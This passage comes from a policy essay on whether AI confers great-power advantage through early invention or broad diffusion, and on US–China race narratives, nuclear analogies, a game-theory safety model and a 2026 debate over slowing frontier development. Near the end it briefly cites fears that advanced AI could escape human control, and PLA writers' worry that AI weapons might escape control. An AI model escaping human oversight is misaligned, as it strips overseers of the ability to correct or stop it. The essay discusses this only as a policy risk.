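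In the third revolution, Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and in several kinds of computer chip. The older theory therefore predicted that Japan would overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because computers spread more widely through the American economy, especially in services, and American universities trained far more people to write software. He also tested statistically whether, in a larger group of countries, those with better software education adopted computers more widely, and the results supported his explanation.

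*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. One reviewer, David Kang, thinks there is a simpler explanation for why Japan did not match the United States in total output. Japan had far fewer people, so it would have had to become much richer per person. Kang also blames Japanese complacency, and attributes the country's growth of only about 1% a year from 1990 to 2019 to governments that avoided necessary reforms.

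Ding answers that Japan was a serious challenger, because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. These figures can't both use the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so:

**total output ≈ 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 43% of the American level**

The 71% figure probably reflects the very strong yen of the time. Kang's point about size holds up well after adjusting for prices, and it makes Japan a poor guide to China, whose total price-adjusted output has already passed America's. But size can't explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up, which is mainly what Ding wants to explain. The avoided reforms may be part of the reason computers did so little for Japanese services.

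Drezner now finds Ding persuasive about the past, though he earlier stated the rival view himself. He doubts that the theory helps much with policy, because nobody can be sure beforehand which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. He also argues that few politicians have a reason to care if the outcome depends on choices made decades earlier. Ding replies that researchers can get early signs from patents by counting how many fields use a new technology's vocabulary. He adds that governments can at least learn from history what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would have joined the American AI workforce.

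### An engine rather than a weapon

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, reached a similar view of AI from military history. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) argues that AI is more like the internal combustion engine or electricity than a missile or a tank. It makes many other things possible, and armed forces still have to decide how to use it.

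His main example of a first mover losing its advantage is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but was the best in the world with battleships, so it used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for its guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy carriers and failed, which shows that an advantage in using a technology can last much longer than one in inventing it.

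Horowitz thinks the advantage of moving first in AI depends on who drives its development. If the important military uses come from commercial products, companies will spread them around the world and leads will be short. Armed forces of similar quality may then compete on numbers, for instance with swarms of cheap drones. If the important uses have no civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, rivals will find them harder to copy and an early lead will be worth more. Expensive computing would also favour the leaders, although a finished model needs much less computing to run than to train.

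Horowitz was writing about narrow systems, such as programs that play Go or label images, and today's models are far more general. But on his main question, events have so far favoured the commercial route. Most of the models the Pentagon wants are commercial products, and other countries can buy many of them or download close substitutes.

### A race to adopt

If diffusion decides who gains, countries still have a reason to hurry, but the race is to adopt AI rather than to develop it first. Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Department of War is largely about adoption. He told officials to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables" and launched seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including one to give the department's three million staff access to leading models. Every military department and command had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow them. Hegseth also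 wants officials to redesign their work as if today's AI had existed when they first set it up, much as factory owners eventually redesigned their factories around electric motors.

The strategy is less convincing on how to tell whether adoption is working. Funding will depend mainly on measures of how much people use the AI systems and how much the systems help with missions. Use is much easier to measure than benefit to missions, and a unit can raise its usage figures without becoming better at fighting.

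The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* supports the strategy, arguing that the Pentagon usually fails at adopting technology rather than inventing it. It warns that sharing data widely gives spies more to steal, and that updating models every month could leave the Pentagon dependent on a few companies. It also proposes measuring how long units take to return to an earlier version when an update fails. The Cipher Brief is more sceptical and reports that the budget did not follow the announcement. It adds that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or equipment that must work after an enemy cuts the connection.

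According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, China's armed forces are already organised for diffusion. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the state steers universities, laboratories and companies towards military needs and makes it easier for civilian firms to win contracts. The evidence includes a CSET study of 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024, in which state-owned companies and defence institutes dominated but many newer suppliers also won work. This shows that the Chinese military buys AI from a wide range of sources, but not that soldiers use it well, which is where the British went wrong with tanks. In August 2025, China's cabinet also set civilian targets in its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for use of AI agents and devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

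Ding expects the United States to do better than China. As The Wire China summarises his argument, political leaders are fixating on the wrong things, and America is better than China at spreading important technologies. In his book, he cites China's weaker software training and slower adoption by businesses. The American economy could have this advantage even if the Chinese military is good at absorbing civilian technology.

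Who is winning also depends on what counts as adoption. In his review of Ding's book, Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks what successful adoption is and who gets to measure it. The American figures from the Council of Economic Advisers and The Cipher Brief show how much the answer can vary.

| Measure of American adoption | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, September 2025 | About 10% |
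| Adoption rate in Stanford's 2026 AI Index | 28% |
| Workers using generative AI at work | About 40% |
| Businesses paying for an AI subscription | 45% |

The 28% adoption rate puts the United States 24th in the world, far behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%. Few people expect either of those countries to become a great power, so high adoption is not enough without a large economy. The 10% figure is probably closest to what Ding has in mind, because it concerns production, but it doesn't show whether the firms have reorganised their work or only bought a new tool.

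### If AI automates research

The strongest objection to all this is that AI might invent better versions of itself, which steam engines and electric motors never did. In the intelligence explosion that Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, the leading country's advantage could become enormous while everyone else was still learning to use earlier models.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows when this would happen. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, always seven months behind, and the leader's first doubling of capability takes a year. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's when later doublings take the same time, less time or more time.

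| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | After 12 months | After 50 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% longer | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| The same | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 20% shorter | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |

The follower is seven months behind in every row. That gap matters much more if progress keeps speeding up, and less if it slows down. So even if AI helps with research, the objection holds only if each improvement speeds up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

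Automation could also shorten the delay before adoption. Ding's theory depends on countries needing years to train engineers and reorganise businesses. An AI system that could do a whole job might need much less training and reorganisation, and could even do the reorganising itself. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in their review whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and could spread by replicating itself. The Council of Economic Advisers leaves such systems out of its analysis, but cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that AI able to do all human work could make the economy grow by 45% a year. At that rate the economy would double in less than two years, and even a short lead would matter a great deal.

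In 2018, Horowitz granted that being first to artificial general intelligence could lock in economic or military leadership, but thought it unlikely that one country would get far enough ahead before others caught up. His doubt is reasonable if rivals can copy the leader's methods or train their models on the answers of the leader's models, but much less so if the leader keeps its best models secret and uses them only for research.

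Ding's account would look weaker if AI improvements of the same size arrived at shorter and shorter intervals, even after allowing for extra chips and staff. Greater use of AI at the leading companies would not be enough, since AI already helps researchers. Another sign would be followers falling further behind on tests of ability that include the leaders' unreleased models, since those are the ones doing the research. A third would be large productivity gains, within months instead of years, at businesses that adopted AI. If AI came to do most of the research and followers still kept pace, Ding's account would look much safer.

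## What the analogies have done to AI strategy

Officials can act on a bad analogy as easily as on a good one, so the weaknesses of these comparisons don't show how much they have influenced decisions. An analogy has changed a decision only if officials would have decided differently without it. That is hard to establish, because people also cite history to support what they already want. For Vietnam, Yuen Foong Khong had declassified records of officials' private discussions, but few such records on AI are public yet. The available evidence is mostly public statements and insiders' accounts, along with an experiment and a mathematical model.

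### Who used the race with China

The most detailed record concerns the general story of a race with China, rather than any particular historical comparison. *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and three co-authors, traces how technology companies used that story. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of the four, draws on advertisements, testimony, company submissions and interviews to follow the story from 2017, when China published its AI plan.

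Some of the people in this record named a precedent. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch. Most of the others named no precedent and simply warned that China would win.

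| When | Who cited China | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | Palantir, Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Pentagon AI budget requests rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | More research money, tighter controls on chip-making equipment | The Biden administration restricted exports of chips and equipment in October 2022 |
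| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests | The governor vetoed it |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | The AI Action Plan included the first two |

The last column shows what happened after each story was told, which doesn't establish that the story caused it. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models, regardless of what people used them for. China may also have influenced him, but it wasn't the reason he gave.

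The evidence is better for the export controls. WIRED traced much of the work on them to a few people, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Officials in these conversations still have an audience, but what they say is closer to the private records Khong used than a speech is. Belief in a race probably did shape what these officials did.

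Officials who accepted the race analogy still disagreed about policy. Several of Biden's officials worried that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever had it lasting dominance, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. Trump's advisers are divided about AGI, and some of them define victory as getting the world to run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes the same split at a conference that September. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that selling certain chips to China was "mortgaging our future", while Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Both accepted that there was a competition. Their forecasts about AGI and what their companies sell explain the disagreement better than their views of China.

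Lobbyists evidently think the story works. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their tone when he mentions China, according to Responsible Statecraft. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told the same magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Neither is neutral, since Andreessen was describing his own success and Hashim is a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all appealed to international competition in their advice on the Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every proposal it made.

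The companies answer that the competition is real. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that they already have a large advantage in computing power and should not waste it. Chhabra (2025), who advised the Biden White House before joining Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. He added that Anthropic refuses to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. That policy costs the company sales, so its leaders probably believe what they say. R Street's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* similarly argues, from outside the industry, that American technological leadership is no longer guaranteed.

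Published estimates put Chinese models only months behind, so the claim that China is close can be true even if it is also profitable. The critics' strongest point concerns China's aims. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage describing the US–China race as largely a fiction and the real race to AGI as one among mostly American companies. In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics who also think the comparison exaggerates China's abilities and encourages the militarisation it describes. The critics have funders too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which under an earlier name funded some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's chip policy.

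### What researchers do with the nuclear age

Academic researchers use history more carefully than lobbyists do, though with less visible effect. For her review of the nuclear analogy, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that study nuclear history to advise on AI. She excluded works that only mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory. The 43 works she included cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Her review is therefore a good guide to how specialists reason from the bomb, but a poor guide to how politicians do.

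The nuclear analogy seems to help most when a researcher asks why a past measure worked or failed and whether the same reason applies to AI. Toby Ord uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. He expects rivals to stay close behind even with wartime security, leaving the leader little time for that research. Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other. They doubt that governments will agree on AI until those governments share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with limits on AI might become no harder than it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips.

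Hatz also notes that the method is limited because there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with a different decision. Her review does not test whether any government changed its policy because of this research. She argues that scholars should keep examining the analogy partly because policymakers already use it.

### An experiment on race framing

Experiments can separate the effect of a frame from the effect of events. In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly gave some of them one of three short texts about AI. One text stressed national leadership, another the dangers of an arms race, and the third common humanity. People who read the arms race text supported cooperation with China more strongly than extra spending on military AI. In the other groups, support for the two was about equal.

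So a warning about racing can shift opinion, while an appeal to national leadership did not tip the balance towards spending. But the experiment is old, and its subjects were members of the public who read a single text. It also tested a warning about arms races in general, not a comparison with a past one. The experiment Matthijs Maas cites, in which crime was described as a "beast" or a "virus", suggests that a comparison can sway some people without changing what most of them prefer. A better test for AI would give officials the same facts about China with and without a comparison to the Manhattan Project.

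### The cost of misjudging a rival

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use game theory to ask what beliefs about a rival do to safety. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has some research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and whatever it puts into safety slows it down:

**performance = capability − safety**

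The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. If it fails, a disaster ruins both sides. A state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The other important quantity is "decisiveness", meaning how reliably better performance brings victory. In a fully decisive race, where the better performer always wins and each side knows how capable the other is:

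**leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (at most 1)**

**rival's safety = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety**

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.6 and enmity is 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and accepts a 25% chance of disaster. The rival values a safe win by the leader at 0.2, so losing is worth 0.15 to it (0.75 × 0.2). To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.15, which would leave it worse off than losing. The leader's choice of 0.75 is therefore the highest safety level that gives the rival no reason to cut its own safety to win.

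Emery-Xu and colleagues do not work out what happens when the leader is wrong about the size of its lead, so the table adds that case. The true lead is always 0.6. The rival knows this and chooses a safety level of 0.15, while the leader acts on what it believes its lead to be.

| What the leader believes | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead is 0.6 (correct) | 0.75 | Leader | 25% |
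| Its lead is 0.2 (overestimates the rival) | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| Its lead is 0.8 (underestimates the rival) | 1 | Rival | 85% |

Overestimating the rival triples the chance of disaster and gains the leader nothing, because it would have won anyway. Underestimating the rival is even worse here, because the leader takes so much care that it loses to a competitor that took hardly any. Advocates of speed can therefore fairly cite the model too, and it gives both sides a reason to seek good intelligence about the rival. When decisiveness is lower, both mistakes do less harm, because a small difference in performance no longer settles the race.

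But accurate information can also make a race more dangerous. States can relax if they learn they are far apart, but both may cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. In the paper's simulations, openness about capabilities makes a race safer when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of a few months could decide the outcome implies very high decisiveness. If he is right, reliable news that China is only months behind could increase the danger.

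The paper offers the missile gap as an example of a state that took risks because it thought it was behind. The example fits the model only loosely, because the danger in the model is an accident with the new technology, whereas the missile gap produced a larger arsenal and contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces performance by a full unit. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would set the United States back perhaps 1–2% in the race. If so, safety measures short of a pause, at least, reduce performance much less than the model assumes.

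### How it looks from China

Chinese officials mostly use different historical analogies. In an article in People's Daily, China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that countries spread rather than weapons they acquire first. Transformer notes that the "AI Plus" policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says of AGI only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a crash programme would require.

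This is decent evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but not proof. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. A secret programme also would not appear in a published plan, just as the Soviet biological weapons programme did not.

American language about AI reaches Chinese debates. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, retold by an American critic of the race story, and it concerned the word "race" rather than the Manhattan Project. But it suggests a plausible way that talk of a race could help cause one. Washington had already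 treated China's 2017 plan as a declaration of intent, and officials in Beijing can read American plans the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and argues that the United States should avoid provoking it.

The Chinese armed forces are more interested in AI as a way to overtake the United States. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, examined about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in PLA Daily, the forces' official newspaper. Of these, 132 discussed military AI, including 40 that covered its use in commanders' decisions and 27 that covered unmanned weapons.

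Some American experts think Chinese theorists overrate AI, but Takagi found plenty of doubt. Contributors warned that weapons might escape control and that fast operations could outrun political leaders. They also pointed out that methods which work on tidy civilian data may fail in battle, where information is incomplete and the enemy tries to deceive. They still wanted to go ahead because they expected AI to create new forms of war and wanted China to design them first.

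One article suggests that AI may make many old military problems irrelevant, just as the car ended the problem of horse manure piling up in London's streets. Another idea is to train a language model on ancient wars so that commanders can ask it for similar cases before a battle. That would supply analogies faster, but someone would still have to check them.

Takagi's own use of history is uneven. He uses Giulio Douhet, an Italian strategist of the 1920s who believed that bombing alone could win wars, as a warning against trusting a single technology. But he ends by asking whether China might surprise the United States as Germany surprised France in the Ardennes in 1940. He credits that German victory to a blitzkrieg theory from the 1920s, an account that Karl-Heinz Frieser's research largely overturned. There is also a limit to his evidence, because a year of official newspaper articles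 shows what the Chinese military is willing to print, which may differ from what its leaders believe or buy.

### The 2026 argument over slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026). Karpf welcomed the warning but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

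Amodei attached a condition about China. American companies should slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". This resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and spend part of it on safety. The condition also sets a firm limit on how much time a slowdown can gain. If Chinese projects keep moving at the old American pace:

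**time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (1 − new pace as a share of the old)**

If the United States has a seven-month lead and slows its progress to half speed, China catches up after 14 months. American companies make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain seven months for safety. At 80% of the old speed, the lead lasts 35 months, but the gain is still seven months. The gain would be larger if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because they would then slow down too.

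Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and governments make.

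Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that months are the wrong measure of a lead. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and as AI does more of the research, more computing power means more AI researchers and faster experiments. The argument is weaker if China pools its computing power and American companies do not, a possibility Parrack considers. If four American companies each held a quarter of the American total, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project.

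Others rejected the slowdown outright. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump, who had just posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". One country might have the best model while the other has more robots or better cyber defences, and drones also need factories, minerals and trained units. Bauschard asks which capability matters, how large the gap would have to be, and how long it would last. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that advanced AI could escape human control, but assumes that a Chinese government would control it well enough to dominate the world. The two fears are compatible if they concern different outcomes,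 and Amodei lists them separately. Bauschard's objection is stronger against people who treat an American victory as the end of the danger.

He also warns that a very large American lead could tempt China to attack Taiwan or American AI projects before the lead became permanent. Rendall and colleagues share this worry and add that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if no such strike were possible. The historical evidence is mixed. Stalin did not attack during the American nuclear monopoly, although he had few means of reaching the United States. Khrushchev did send missiles to Cuba after the Americans announced how far ahead they were.

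Each of these positions depends on a claim about the past, whether or not its author names a precedent.

| Position | Advice | Historical claim it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leavy | Keep racing | Whoever gets a powerful technology first stays ahead |
| Amodei | Slow down, by no more than the lead | A rival's lead is dangerous, and leaders can give up speed in time |
| Parrack | Slow down, and protect the advantage in computing power | Greater resources matter more than a head start |
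| Bauschard | Compete, but say what for | Power comes from a whole economy and army, and large leads can provoke rivals |
| Lifland | Pause and negotiate | Rivals can agree on limits and keep to them |

The United States and China have meanwhile started to talk about AI. In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that they were considering official talks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US,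 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement included this.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a deal that binds both countries. The failure of the Baruch Plan supports his claim about China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives less support to his strategy of using trade threats, because the superpowers reached it through a shared interest rather than economic pressure. The incident channel has a more modest precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline helped the two governments communicate in an emergency but did not limit the weapons either of them built.
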